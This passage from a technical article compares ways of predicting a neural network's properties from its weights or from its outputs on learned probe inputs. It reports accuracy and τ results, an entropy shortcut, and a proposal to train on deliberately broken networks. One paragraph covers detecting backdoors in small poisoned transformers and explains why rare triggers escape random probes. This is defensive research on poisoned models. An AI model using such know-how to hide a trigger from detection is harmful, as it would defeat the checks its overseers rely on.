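| Weights, with reordering symmetry (Navon and colleagues) | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Weights, with both symmetries (Kalogeropoulos and colleagues) | 96.6% | 80.8% |
| Outputs for 128 learned inputs | 95.5% | 80.8% |
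| Outputs for 128 ProbeGen inputs | 98.4% | 87.7% |

The statistics beat the fully connected network on flattened weights, even when that network was trained on reordered copies, but fell far behind the symmetric classifiers. Those classifiers must have used information that the baseline's classifier couldn't extract from whole-layer statistics. The comparison is unusually favourable to ProbeGen, because a neural field's outputs are the pixels of the picture. Kahana and colleagues found that a person could often recognise the digit from 128 well-chosen points out of 784.

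ProbeGen also did best at predicting the accuracy of image classifiers. On CIFAR10 Wild Park, a varied collection of small convolutional networks, its τ was 0.932, compared with 0.817 for a graph-based classifier that read only weights and 0.719 for weight statistics. Adding 128 learned inputs to the graph-based classifier raised its τ to 0.885, but the combined classifier still reads the weights and can use their statistics. On Unterthiner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, ProbeGen needed 3.4 billion arithmetic operations per batch, compared with 94.6 billion for the graph-based classifier.

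A classifier that reads a network's outputs may still not measure the intended property. In Wild Park, accurate networks tend to give sharply peaked probabilities, and Kahana and colleagues found that the entropy of the outputs, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, alone predicted accuracy with a τ of 0.877. But confidence can change without any change in accuracy. If a network gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax assigns the top class a probability of 67 percent. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 raises that to more than 99.9 percent, but the network still chooses the same class for every image. A predictor that relied on entropy would probably raise its estimate of the network's accuracy, though Kahana and colleagues don't report this test.

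Rare behaviour is a more serious problem because the inputs may not trigger it. In the miniature transformers of Kabra and colleagues, where one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, 128 random inputs would all miss it 88 percent of the time. Training might find a trigger that many poisoned networks in the collection share, but the learned inputs may be useless against a new trigger. Kahana and colleagues include no backdoor experiment. Their method also requires outputs to have the same meaning in every base model, which rules out a repository of classifiers with different classes. Training it on very large models would require a lot of computation, since it must run several models at once and backpropagate through them.

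Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) studied a related approach for recurrent networks. According to Meynent and colleagues, the "functionalist" loss in that study trains a decoder to imitate the original network's outputs, without reconstructing its weights. Kahana and colleagues credit the study with early evidence that choosing inputs separately for each recurrent network can work. Choosing inputs this way could help to explore behaviour that changes gradually. It would be less useful for a trigger that has no effect until all its parts are present, because the outputs from earlier inputs would not help in choosing the next one.

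### Training on broken functions

A classifier could be trained on counterexamples to the rule that predicts accuracy from weight statistics. For each base model, a researcher would add a copy, permute its weights in a way that breaks its function, and label it with its measured accuracy. Suppose the original is right on 50 percent of images and the copy on 10 percent. Their weight statistics are identical, so a rule based only on those statistics must predict the same accuracy for both. Its best compromise is 30 percent, which is off by 20 points for each model. To reduce the error further, the classifier must use information about how the weights are arranged.

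Navon, Kalogeropoulos, Kahana and their colleagues describe no training of this kind, and Meynent and colleagues used only altered copies that behave identically. The closest example is Kabra and colleagues' matrix multiplication exercise, which had no shortcut. Their language model learned to use the individual rows, but only for single multiplications.

Counterexamples could create a new shortcut. Training makes neighbouring layers fit together, and a shuffle disturbs this, so a classifier might learn to recognise damaged networks. It could then predict 10 percent for those and use the old statistics for the rest. Adding shuffled clean networks to a backdoor collection wouldn't prevent this. The collection might then contain clean and poisoned networks, both intact and shuffled. If only the intact poisoned ones still have a working backdoor, the rule "poisoned statistics and no damage"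 classifies them all correctly without representing any backdoor.

Less obvious edits, such as swapping two output units, would make this harder because they leave the hidden layers intact. Such a swap would eliminate roughly a fifth of the correct answers from an image classifier that was equally accurate on all ten classes. To predict that drop, a weight classifier would have to work out which features belong to which class. A fair test would also use a kind of edit absent from training. For instance, a weight classifier trained on networks with shuffled hidden layers could be tested on networks with swapped outputs, and its predictions should follow their measured accuracy.
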